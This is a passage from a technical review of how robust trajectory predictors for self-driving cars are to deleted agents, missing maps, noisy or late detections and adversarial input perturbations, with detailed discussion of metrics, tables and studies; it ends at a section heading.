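- all causal agents.

Deleting the causal agents checks that models react when they should, so a larger error there isn't necessarily a fault.

The average error hardly changed. When MultiPath++ lost all non-causal agents, its minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or by 5%. But an average can stay the same while individual scenes change a lot. Suppose the error rises from 0.4 m to 0.7 m in one scene and falls from 0.7 m to 0.4 m in another. The changes of +0.3 m and −0.3 m cancel, and the mean is 0.55 m both times. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its direction:

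$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{perturbed}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\big| .$$

In the example, Abs(Δ) is 0.3 m. For MultiPath++ it was 0.141 m, which is 37.5% of the original error.

MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of the scenes and less accurate in 57%. The mean absolute change in error was 0.141 m and the mean signed change was 0.019 m. Averaged over all scenes, increases therefore contributed (0.141 + 0.019)/2 = 0.080 m and decreases 0.061 m. Dividing these by the shares of scenes gives a mean change of about 0.14 m in both directions, so the average error rose almost entirely because more scenes got worse than better.

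A model's minADE can improve when the model loses information because the metric depends only on the closest of six modes. Almost any change to the modes will bring one nearer to the ground truth in some scenes. Even deleting the causal agents reduced the error in 42.7% of scenes.

In most scenes, the error changed by no more than 0.1 m. In a small number, it changed by more than 1 m, and occasionally by as much as 8 m. These cases matter most for safety, and a single mean such as Abs(Δ) doesn't show how many there are.

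### Comparing predictions without the ground truth

Abs(Δ) can also miss changes. If a deletion moves five of the six modes but leaves the closest one in place, Abs(Δ) is zero. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a measure that directly compares the predictions from before and after the deletion. They draw both sets of six trajectories on a grid of 0.5 m squares, then divide the number of squares that both sets touch by the number that either set touches. This ratio, known as intersection over union, is 1 if the paths are the same and 0 if they have no square in common. It is unrelated to the overlap rate, which counts predicted collisions.

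The measure ignores probabilities and timing, and it treats changes along the road differently from changes across it. For example, a single straight path of 80 m touches 160 squares. If the model now predicts half the speed, the path shrinks to 40 m and the ratio is 0.5. If the path instead moves half a metre sideways, it can fall entirely into the neighbouring column of squares, and the ratio is 0. The measure is better for finding scenes to inspect than for judging how serious a change is.

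Its results agreed with those for Abs(Δ). Deleting only a few non-causal agents changed predictions the least, and deleting all the causal or all the non-causal agents changed them much more.

Another measure in the study is the smallest distance between any trajectory predicted before the deletion and any predicted after it. Wayformer had the lowest values, 0.014 m without the non-causal agents and 0.016 m without the causal ones. Roelofs and colleagues point out that it may react less to deletions in general, so the low values don't show that it can identify which agents matter. The measure is also very lenient, since it is zero if even one of the six trajectories is unchanged.

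### Results by model, speed and training

The table shows how deleting all non-causal agents affected six models. A model labeled "All agents" was trained to predict every agent in the scene, while the others were trained to predict only the self-driving car. The marginal version of SceneTransformer predicts each agent separately, and the joint version predicts them together.

| Model | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) relative to minADE before |
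|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

The relative change ranges from 25% to 38%, but ranking models by it can be misleading. The all-agents version of MultiPath++ has the lowest percentage but the largest change in metres, because its original error is more than twice that of the other version. A developer could lower the percentage by making the model less accurate.

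Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) was 0.145 m for deleting the causal agents, 0.131 m for the non-causal agents, 0.089 m for the stationary agents and 0.051 m for as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones. Deleting all the non-causal agents has nearly the same effect as deleting the causal agents, but there are nearly seven times as many of them. When the numbers are equal, deleting causal agents has almost three times the effect. The models therefore distinguish between the two groups to some extent, although part of the difference may arise because causal agents are closer.

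Roelofs and colleagues also sliced these results and found that Abs(Δ) was larger when a greater share of the agents were deleted and when the car was moving faster. The effect of speed may be partly due to scale, as with other errors in metres. Deleting distant agents usually had less effect, especially on Wayformer. SceneTransformer responded more erratically to these deletions, which Roelofs and colleagues tentatively attribute to its use of one coordinate frame for the whole scene.

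More training data reduced Abs(Δ) for the all-agents version of MultiPath++, from 0.448 m (37% of the model's error) with a tenth of the data to 0.226 m (25%) with all of it. Randomly deleting agents during training also reduced Abs(Δ), and it required no human labels. When each stationary agent that the model did not have to predict had a 10% chance of being deleted, Abs(Δ) fell from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and the ordinary error fell from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. Deleting moving agents as well reduced Abs(Δ) less, to 0.209 m, and raised the ordinary error to 0.948 m.

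Roelofs and colleagues then trained on part of the labelled data, deleting only non-causal agents. Abs(Δ) fell from 0.150 m to 0.138 m, but the relative change fell only from 38% to 37%. Most of the drop in Abs(Δ) therefore came with better overall accuracy.

### Whether the models rely on irrelevant agents

Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models learn spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. They offer four hypotheses to explain the sensitivity.

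One possible cause of this sensitivity is overfitting. The validation error of MultiPath++ began to rise after 210,000 training steps, and a version trained for a million steps was more sensitive to deletions. In one scene, after deletions had made the road emptier, it predicted that the car would slow down. Another possible cause is the dataset shift mentioned earlier, since scenes as empty as those left by deletions are rare in the training data. Models may also infer the shape of the road from the agents on it instead of from the map. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. Finally, nothing forces the six modes to cover every plausible manoeuvre. In some of the worst cases, a deletion changed which manoeuvres the model predicted, and the new predictions missed the one the car actually made.

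Only the overfitting explanation clearly involves spurious correlation. The dataset-shift explanation is hard to exclude, because deleting all non-causal agents removes 87% of the agents in an average scene. A model could respond sensibly to each agent in normal traffic and still fail on a nearly empty road. Training with a 10% chance of deletion doesn't settle the question, because it rarely produces such empty scenes. Roelofs and colleagues also tried 50% and 80%, but report only the results for 10%, which worked best. However, emptiness can't be the whole explanation, because deleting only as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones leaves most of the traffic in place and still changed the error by 8% to 16%.

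The definition of robustness has a more basic problem, which is that an agent can be informative without influencing the focal car. Suppose the focal car and a car in the next lane both brake for a red light, and the focal car would brake even if the other car were absent. If the model's information about the light is missing or ambiguous, the neighbour's braking is good evidence that the light is red. Deleting the neighbour leaves the ground truth unchanged, but the model's prediction should become less certain. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same kind of inference can go wrong. Two cars move in almost the same way until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A model that has learned to extend the shared pattern predicts that the turning car will go the same way as the other, and a self-driving car that relies on this prediction may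 collide with the turning car.

Some of Abs(Δ) may also be noise, because Abs(Δ) can't be negative and small random movements in the output always add to it. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) provides evidence on this by measuring each agent's contribution with Shapley values. The method adds the agents to a scene in every possible order, or in a random sample of orders, and averages the change in error when a given agent is added. Suppose the error is 1.0 with no other agents, 0.8 with only A, 1.1 with only B and 0.9 with both. A reduces the error by 0.2 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.2. B's is +0.1, and the two values add up to the total change of −0.1.

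Jost and colleagues trained QEANet, a predictor for nuScenes, five times with different random seeds. When they ran one trained model repeatedly, the same agents usually helped. But the agents that helped varied across the five models almost as much as if they had been picked at random. There should have been more overlap if the models had all learned the same spurious pattern from the data. Much of the influence of irrelevant agents therefore seems to come from chance in the training run, although the five models could also have learned different spurious patterns. The distinction matters little for safety, since the forecast depends on irrelevant agents in both cases.

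### Disputes over the labels

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023, presented at CVPR 2025), Rahimi, Luan and colleagues object to the labels because, they argue, annotators miss indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian causes another pedestrian to change course, which makes the focal agent slow down.

They also object that annotators judged agents individually, while the test deletes them together. If two pedestrians are blocking a car's path, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the car drive on. Roelofs and colleagues use this example themselves to criticise software that ranks agents by removing them one at a time, and their annotators would presumably have marked both pedestrians. Under the written instructions, however, an agent is non-causal if the driver would do the same with or without it, which is true of each pedestrian taken alone.

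If deleting a group of agents would have changed the driver's behaviour, a model is right to change its forecast, but the test penalises it for doing so. Group deletion therefore seems more likely to understate a model's robustness, although Rahimi and colleagues write that the method can exaggerate it.

Their alternative is to simulate each scene with and without an agent. They use ORCA, a rule-based program in which simulated pedestrians steer around the people they can see. The causal effect of agent $i$ is the average distance between the focal agent's two paths,

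$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y_\varnothing - y_i \rVert ,$$

where $y_\varnothing$ is the path in the full scene and $y_i$ the path without agent $i$. Agents with an effect below 0.02 count as non-causal and those above 0.1 as causal. A causal agent is indirect if the focal agent never sees it. In these simulations, the focal agent often changed its path when more than two non-causal neighbours disappeared at once, so the objection to group deletion holds at least for simulated crowds.

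Rahimi and colleagues trained six predictors on the simulated scenes and compared each agent's effect on the model's forecast with that agent's true effect. The mean error was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal agents, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct causal agents and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect causal agents. They conclude that models are already partly robust to irrelevant agents and that their main weakness is underestimating the effects of causal agents, particularly indirect ones.

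The evidence supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. A model that ignored all other agents would have an error below 0.02 for non-causal agents, because their true effect is below 0.02 by definition. All six models had larger errors. The simulated scenes also contain only 1.3 non-causal agents out of 13 on average, and the test deletes one at a time. In WOMD, 87% of the agents are non-causal, and the main test deletes all of them. The simulation results are therefore compatible with a large Abs(Δ) on real traffic.

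Simulated labels can still improve a predictor. Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBot on the real pedestrian dataset ETH-UCY while also training its internal representation to rank simulated agents by their causal effect. The average displacement error of its single forecast fell from 0.517 m to 0.494 m. When they instead mixed in simulated scenes and randomly deleted non-causal agents from them, following Roelofs and colleagues, the error was 0.508 m. The labels helped even though ORCA is a poor model of real pedestrians, with an error of 1.28 m when used to forecast them. But ORCA's labels are exact only for simulated crowds, and they can't be used to check whether annotators were right about a particular driver.

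*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for the human labels. The study used them to choose which agents to evaluate in TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic simulator that normally controls every agent. Forcing the self-driving car to follow its recorded path instead changed the realism score by 0.042 on average for the causal agents, compared with 0.025 for the agents usually evaluated. In one scene, the self-driving car stopped at a traffic light and the simulated car behind drove into it. Agents that influence a car are often influenced by it in return, so the larger change for causal agents is what one would expect if the labels capture real interactions, although simple proximity could produce a similar result.

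### Newer models

Ahmadi and colleagues repeated the non-causal deletion with MTR and with their own model, CRiTIC. CRiTIC has an extra network that estimates, for each pair of agents, whether one influences the other. A training penalty keeps the number of these causal links small, and the predictor uses attention only between linked agents. Jost and colleagues later trained MTR and a related model, EDA, five times each on a fifth of WOMD, and then tested them. The table gives Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original minADE.

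| Study | Model | Without non-causal agents | Without causal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues | MultiPath++ | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Roelofs and colleagues | SceneTransformer | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Roelofs and colleagues | Wayformer | 25.7% | 31.1% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | MTR | 21.5% | – |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 16.0% | – |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 9.9% | – |
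| Jost and colleagues | MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| Jost and colleagues | EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

When CRiTIC keeps 4% of its links, it is less than half as sensitive to the deletion as MTR, but it is also less accurate. Its minADE was 0.389 m before the deletion and 0.399 m after it, while MTR's was 0.339 m before and 0.360 m after. On average, MTR without the non-causal agents was still more accurate than CRiTIC with all of them. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a model that ignores all other agents would be 100% robust on this test, and they recommend considering robustness together with the number of links a model keeps.

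CRiTIC's links agree only moderately with the human labels. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing would score about 0.13, the share of agents that are causal. Some disagreement is expected because CRiTIC uses Granger causality, an idea from economics in which one agent "causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future. The braking car in the next lane would count as causal under this definition, but not under the annotators' instructions.

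Jost and colleagues found that deleting the causal agents has four to five times the effect of deleting all the others. For the 2022 models, the two effects were nearly equal, so the newer models probably separate the two groups better. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, as the two figures for MTR show, and a different original error could shift them. But a different original error would move both columns in the same direction, whereas here the non-causal figure is lower and the causal figure much higher.

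The deletion test suggests that MTR depends on causal agents far more than on the rest. This is difficult to reconcile with Jost and colleagues' conclusion, based on Shapley values, that MTR does not prioritise causally relevant agents. They found that causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its forecasts, but that comparison counts how often an agent helps and ignores the size of the improvement.

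The broader claim that many surrounding agents make predictions worse also holds much more strongly on nuScenes than on WOMD. On nuScenes, QEANet had a minADE of 1.053 m with all surrounding agents, 1.116 m with none and 0.961 m with only those that helped according to their Shapley values. On WOMD, the figures for MTR were 0.700 m, 0.893 m and 0.695 m, so removing the unhelpful agents barely reduced the error. Even the gain on nuScenes is probably too optimistic, because identifying the helpful agents requires the ground truth, and some of them will have helped only by chance.

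Jost and colleagues also tried to make models more selective with an information bottleneck, a component that limits how much information about the surrounding agents reaches the predictor. With it, EDA's sensitivity to removing non-causal agents fell from 17.0% to 14.8%, and its sensitivity to removing causal agents fell from 72.7% to 65.6%. They count both drops as improvements in robustness, but the second is harder to interpret because models should react when causal agents are removed.

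## Missing, late and noisy inputs

Even in ordinary traffic, a self-driving car's information about its surroundings can be wrong or incomplete. Its detector may miss a cyclist, its tracker may have followed an oncoming car for only a fraction of a second, or it may have no map. To test for such faults, researchers corrupt the input or give the predictor the output of real perception software. These tests differ from deleting an agent, which changes the traffic but leaves the measurements perfect.

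### Why benchmark inputs are cleaner

Public datasets contain few of these faults because their makers worked to remove them. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used later frames to correct WOMD's tracks. This removes jitter, but it could also leak a little information about the future. A car's corrected heading might already reflect a turn that an onboard system would detect only a moment later.

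Argoverse 2 also comes from offline processing. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* that it includes objects up to 250 m from the recording car. Their own model of a car's sensors detects nothing beyond 140 m.

*Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of perturbation. Disruptive perturbations imitate faults and make the input less reliable. Complementing perturbations imitate situations that could occur but are missing from the recordings, such as a street without its parked cars. The deletions in the previous section are complementing, and their main difficulty was whether the ground truth still held, a problem that disruptive perturbations avoid.

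Missing, late and noisy inputs often give the model less information. Even an ideal model would predict worse without a map, so the rise in error when the map is removed combines this unavoidable loss with the model's failure to cope with a missing input it wasn't trained to handle. Comparison with a model trained without the map gives a rough idea of how large each part is.

### Three faults from a test vehicle

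Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested four models on about 63,600 WOMD trajectories, using faults they had encountered when running prediction models in their own vehicle. They removed all road information, kept only the most recent observation of each agent to simulate late detection, or rotated the focal agent's last measured heading by 90 degrees. Heading errors in the vehicle had been larger than they expected, and the 90-degree rotation represents an extreme case. The table gives minADE in metres.

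| Model | Clean input | No road map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

MultiPath++ sometimes predicted paths that left the road when it had no map, and also when it had the map but agents were detected late. Late detections degraded MotionCNN's predictions more because its input images show positions but not speeds, so it needs several positions to estimate an agent's speed.

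The constant-velocity rule uses none of the inputs that the faults damage, so its error stays the same. MultiPath++ was far more accurate even without a map or a history, so a stable error does not make the rule the safest choice. The rule is still a useful reference. With one observation, the LSTM did worse than constant velocity, even though that observation includes the velocity, which is all the rule needs.

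### Why a wrong heading does so much damage

Most predictors first redraw the scene from the focal agent's point of view, which makes training easier because every agent then starts in the same place and faces the same way. Let $p$ be any point in the scene, such as a point on a lane, $p_0$ the agent's last position and $\theta$ its heading. With $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, the model receives

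$$p' = R(-\theta)\,(p - p_0).$$

The agent is now at the origin and faces along the x-axis. If the measured heading is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the model instead receives

$$R(-\theta-\varepsilon)\,(p-p_0) = R(-\varepsilon)\,p',$$

so every lane, every neighbour and the agent's own past turn around the agent by the same angle. All distances in the scene are still correct. But in training, the road ahead nearly always ran along the x-axis and the agent's history lay behind it. After a 90-degree error, the road runs across the agent's apparent direction of travel and the history comes in from the side.

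Suppose the network nevertheless predicts that the agent will continue along the x-axis. When the prediction is converted back to road coordinates, the whole path is off by an angle $\varepsilon$. If the agent travels a distance $d$, the error at the end is $2d\sin(\varepsilon/2)$. For a car that covers 80 m in 8 seconds, the final position is off by 113 m if the heading error is 90 degrees, 14 m if it is 10 degrees and 1.4 m if it is 1 degree. The forecast error caused by a wrong heading therefore grows with the distance travelled, while an error of 1 m in the agent's position mostly shifts the forecast by 1 m.

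The constant velocity model is unaffected because it takes the velocity in each direction as a separate input, which the test does not change. A 90-degree error in that velocity would send its forecast sideways too.

### Retraining on the same faults

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then trained a new version of each learned model for each fault, using the original data plus a damaged copy. The table gives minADE in metres, first on clean input and then on input with the fault used in training.

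| Model | Trained for missing maps | Trained for late detections | Trained for heading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | – | 5.17 / 9.37 | 5.39 / 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.35 / 1.59 | 1.34 / 1.75 | 1.45 / 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.56 / 1.81 | 1.28 / 2.40 | 1.33 / 1.31 |

MultiPath++ became almost insensitive to the heading error, and its minADE under that error fell from 20.70 m to 1.31 m. This is possible because the agent's past positions still show which way it was moving, and a network can learn to rely on them more than on the heading.

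Missing maps reduce accuracy more. On clean input, the retrained MultiPath++ had 16% higher error than the original (1.56 m against 1.34 m). Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report that losing the map raised the retrained model's error by only 16%, but they measure this from its higher clean error. Measured from the original 1.34 m, the rise is 35%. Retraining removed about half of the error that the missing map had added for MultiPath++ and 87% for MotionCNN, so most of MotionCNN's added error came from unfamiliarity with missing maps.

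Retraining for late detections helped MotionCNN a lot but barely improved MultiPath++. The lost history can't fully explain this, because MultiPath++ receives the agent's speed directly and should need the history less. The LSTM also remained worse than constant velocity. A network that still performs poorly after retraining may have failed to learn to use the information that was left, so its results don't prove that the information it needed is gone.

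It is doubtful how much of this improvement counts as robustness, because each model was retrained on the same fault it was tested on. In the heading experiment, the offset was always 90 degrees, so a network could pass by learning to recognise only the normal orientation and the 90-degree one, and still fail at 45 degrees. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues don't report how a model trained for one fault handles another. They accept that the method protects only against faults developers have thought of, and they consider a complete list of faults unrealistic. Testing on a fault or a severity left out of training would be more informative.

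Damaged input also improved many individual forecasts. Removing the map from the retrained MotionCNN's input reduced its error for about half of the trajectories, although the average error rose by 0.24 m. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the models haven't learned the true relationships in the scene. They may be right, but scoring only the best of several modes produces some improvements by chance, as it did in the deletion tests. A simpler explanation also fits the result, namely that the map matters a lot in a minority of scenes, such as turns, and barely at all in the rest.

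### Losing part of the scene

Perception usually fails on only part of a scene. In *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*, Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023) imitated detectors that find 95%, 90% or 80% of the objects by randomly hiding lane segments or surrounding agents. On nuScenes, PGP's minADE with five modes was 1.30 m on complete input. Hiding a fifth of the lane segments raised it to 1.54 m, while hiding a fifth of the agents raised it only to 1.32 m. Even with no surrounding agents, it was 1.42 m. DenseTNT was also more sensitive to missing lanes than to missing agents on the original Argoverse dataset.

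PGP plans routes through a graph of connected lane segments, so one missing segment may cut off the correct route. Missing agents have a small effect on average, but Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that most recorded scenes contain no interaction that strongly affects the focal agent. If so, a random deletion will usually remove an irrelevant agent, and the average can't show what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian for whom a car is about to brake. Slicing the results by whether a causal agent was missing would help show this.

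Random deletion also spreads missed detections too evenly. When a lorry blocks the view, a real detector tends to miss the same object for many frames, along with other objects near it.

### Forecasting from real detections

Researchers can avoid guessing what perception errors look like by testing predictors on the output of real perception software instead of invented faults. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) did this on nuScenes in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*. They took tracks from seven detection and tracking systems, three that use lidar and four that use only cameras, and passed them to two predictors trained on clean data, AgentFormer and LaPred.

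Scoring becomes harder because the tracks aren't labelled with the real agents they belong to. Xu and colleagues matched tracks to recorded agents whose centres were at most 2 m away at the moment of prediction. They then calculated a forecasting average precision, which has a maximum of 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the agent's detected position is within 2 m of its true position and at least one mode ends within 4 m of its true final position. Missed agents and false detections both lower the score.

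LaPred scored 0.757 with perfect tracks, 0.317 with tracks from VoxelNext, the lidar system that gave it the highest score, and between 0.142 and 0.198 with tracks from the camera systems. Its minADE changed much less, rising from 1.21 m with perfect tracks to 1.67 m with VoxelNext, because minADE leaves out agents that the detector missed. The published counts imply that VoxelNext missed about half of the recorded objects. Leaving out missed agents can even make a predictor look better. If 80 nearby agents have an error of 1 m and 20 distant ones an error of 3 m, the mean is 1.4 m, but it falls to 1 m if the detector misses all the distant agents.

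Xu and colleagues also added errors to the clean tracks one type at a time. Misplaced agents did the most harm and swapped identities the least. Identity errors also did little harm when a real tracker had to link perfect positions into tracks, with LaPred's score falling only from 0.757 to 0.730. *SHARP* (2026) reports that its predictor, which carries information from one short time window to the next, also works well when some agents' identities are lost or confused between windows.

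The ranking of the other errors is less certain. Xu and colleagues set the misplacement at 2 m, but the real systems' average position error was 0.24 m to 0.64 m. They also never removed an agent at the moment of prediction, since the model would then have nothing to forecast, so their results understate the harm from missed detections.

Retraining helped much less here than it did with synthetic faults. Further training on VoxelNext's tracks raised LaPred's score from 0.317 to 0.339, and training on randomly shifted positions lowered it slightly. Xu and colleagues conclude that simple adaptation can't close the gap. But much of the gap comes from agents missing from the predictor's input, which it can't forecast however it is trained. The gains were larger among detected agents. With tracks from the camera system UniAD, minADE fell from 2.14 m to 1.61 m.

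Perception software also makes fewer errors on the scenes it was trained on than on new ones. MapTR, which builds maps from camera images, had a mean average precision of 94.7 on its training scenes and 62.8 on the validation scenes. A predictor trained on MapTR's output from those training scenes therefore gets inputs with fewer errors than it will get on new scenes. Developers could avoid this by training the predictor on output from scenes that were kept out of the perception software's training.

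Xu and colleagues also compared the two conventional predictors with ViP3D and UniAD, which learn perception and prediction together. With six modes, LaPred running on UniAD's tracks had a higher average precision than UniAD (0.143 against 0.117) but a worse minADE (2.50 m against 1.84 m). The study's conclusion that joint training brought no advantage therefore depends on the measure used, and it concerns systems from 2023.

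### Maps built while driving

Detailed maps are expensive to make and maintain, so some systems build their own from sensor data as they drive. Xu and colleagues gave these sensor-built maps to predictors trained on curated maps. The table shows the predictors' minADE in metres before and after further training with sensor-built maps.

| Predictor | Map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | curated | 1.85 | – |
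| AgentFormer | none | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| AgentFormer | SimpleBEV | 3.13 | 1.86 |
| LaPred | curated | 1.24 | – |
| LaPred | none | 2.39 | 1.65 |
| LaPred | MapTR | 2.27 | 1.67 |

Before further training, AgentFormer did better with no map than with SimpleBEV's map, so an unfamiliar map can apparently be worse than none. But in an earlier version of the study, *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the SimpleBEV map was slightly better than none (2.71 m against 2.75 m). After further training, AgentFormer was almost as accurate with SimpleBEV's map as with the curated one. Even then, LaPred remained well short of its original accuracy, and its minADE was no better with MapTR's map than without one. One reason may be that these maps cover only the area around the car, while curated maps also cover the roads that distant agents are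 about to take.

ViP3D has a minADE of 3.54 m in this test both with and without a map. Further training without maps slightly improved the model, which suggests that it had never learned to use them. As with deleted agents, a model can appear robust to a fault because it ignores the affected input.

A predictor normally treats the map it receives as certain. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) gives the example of mapping software that mistakenly draws a sharp bend, which the predictor then confidently predicts a car will follow. Recent work therefore also gives the predictor an estimate of how reliable each part of the map is. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used such estimates to reduce the minADE of HiVT, a transformer predictor, by 8% and its miss rate by 22% on nuScenes. But *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) finds that the benefit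 depends on how the agent is moving, and proposes using the estimates selectively.

### Choosing realistic noise

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues complain that studies often add random noise without explaining its size. If the noise doesn't resemble real errors, the measured loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the loss in a real vehicle, and a remedy developed against that noise may not work there. Salehi and colleagues show how much can depend on such details.

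One study tested five transformer predictors on Argoverse 2 with two sources of noise. Objects the car can see receive sensing noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 times their distance. The same rule applies to position, speed and heading, so for an object 100 m away the standard deviations are 0.1 m, 0.1 m/s and 0.1 radians. For hidden or distant objects, the car relies on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. The sender may not know its own position exactly, so these objects receive position noise with a standard deviation of up to 2 m.

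DeMo++, one of the highest-ranked models on the dataset's leaderboard, had a minADE of 0.61 m on clean data, 0.86 m with sensing noise and 2.46 m when the strongest V2X noise was added. Its miss rate rose from 12% to 16% and then to 33%. Salehi and colleagues describe the models as largely robust to sensing noise, but 0.86 m is 41% above the clean error. Heading noise may be responsible for this increase. The test applies the same value, 0.1, to position in metres and heading in radians, although there is no physical reason to do so. A position error of 0.1 m is minor, but a heading error of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) is enough to move the end of a 60 m path by 6 m if the model relies on it.

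The assumed sensor range mattered less. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of DeMo++, assumed that a car sees every unobstructed object up to 110 m away and some up to 200 m. The later study reduced these limits to 90 m and 140 m, so the car depends on V2X for more objects. In both studies, the strongest noise multiplied the error by about four.

Salehi and colleagues then retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five, with V2X noise of 0.1 m to 2 m. Errors stayed below about 1.2 times their clean values within that range and below about 1.5 times at 5 m. The 5 m result is stronger evidence of robustness than success on the exact fault used in training, although only the amount of noise was new.

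The result probably also depends on how the noise behaves over time. The description suggests that each time step receives an independent random error, and a model can largely average such errors out. Fitting a straight line to 50 positions, each with an independent error of 2 m, locates the car's current position to within about 0.6 m. But satellite positioning errors often persist for many seconds, and if all 50 positions are off by the same 2 m, averaging cannot remove the error. At best, the model could detect it from the car's misalignment with its lane. Retraining might therefore help much less with real V2X errors. The original models might also be less affected, because a constant offset leaves the car's apparent speed intact, while independent errors of 2 m make the car seem to jump back and forth ten times a second.

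Retraining worked better than smoothing the focal agent's track with a Kalman filter before giving it to the original model. With 5 m of noise, DeMo++ had a minFDE of about 1.5 m after retraining and 3.0 m with the filter. But Salehi and colleagues had configured the filter for position errors of 0.3 m, so it gave the noisy measurements far too much weight. A filter tuned to the actual noise might have done better.

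Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, base the noise on measurements instead. They run a tracker on pedestrian recordings, compare its output with the true positions and estimate how the sizes of its errors are distributed. For each pedestrian they draw an error scale $\sigma$ from this distribution and generate errors $n_t$ that change gradually:

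$$n_{t+1} = n_t - \theta\, n_t\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\theta$ (unrelated to the heading above) sets how fast old errors fade. If $\theta\,\Delta t = 0.1$, each step keeps 90% of the previous error. The method covers errors in pedestrians' positions and uncertainty about which detection belongs to which pedestrian, but not missed observations or completed identity swaps.

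Developers of a self-driving car could measure all of these faults by running its onboard software on recorded drives and comparing the output with carefully processed tracks of the same drives. This would show how errors vary with distance, how long they last and which ones occur together. Large errors may be too rare to appear in the recorded drives, so a test should also include errors larger than those measured and report results for each error level separately. Random noise tests only a model's response to typical faults, and a search for the most harmful noise of a given size would find larger prediction errors.

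## Worst-case perturbations and certified bounds

An adversarial attack is a search for the small change to a predictor's input that does the most harm. The term comes from computer security, and several studies imagine a hostile driver who follows a calculated path to mislead a self-driving car. The search is useful even if no such drivers exist, because it measures how large an error a small change can cause.

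### Attacks as constrained maximization

To set up an attack, a researcher chooses an objective $J$, such as the prediction error, and a set $C$ of allowed changes. A search method then looks for the change $\delta$ in that set that makes the objective largest:

$$\max_{\delta \in C}\; J\big(M(X+\delta),\, Y\big).$$

If $J$ is an ordinary error measure $\ell$, the average over scenes is a worst-case version of the perturbation error $R_\tau$ defined earlier:

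$$R_C = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in C}\,\ell\big(M(X+\delta), Y\big)\Big].$$

Many attacks maximize the average displacement error. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also maximizes the deviation in a chosen direction, because a falsely predicted lane change would affect the self-driving car differently from a falsely predicted acceleration. A collision attack instead minimizes the distance between the forecast and the self-driving car's own path, so that the car brakes needlessly to avoid a predicted crash.

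The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It computes how the objective would respond to a slight change in each input number and takes a small step in the direction that increases the objective fastest. If the step leads outside $C$, the method moves back to the nearest allowed change. It typically repeats this process about 100 times. The method is a white-box attack, meaning that it requires access to the model's parameters. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, for example by trying many candidate changes and shifting them towards the best one found so far.

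The worst change to an input can do much more harm than random noise of the same size. For example, if an output depends linearly on $d$ input numbers, the worst change of a given total size moves it about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random change of that size. A history of 12 positions has 24 coordinates, so the factor is about 5. Neural networks aren't linear, but they often behave roughly linearly over small changes.

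The search can also get stuck on a perturbation that causes more error than its neighbours but not the most in the set, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the maximum.

### Attacks on histories and maps

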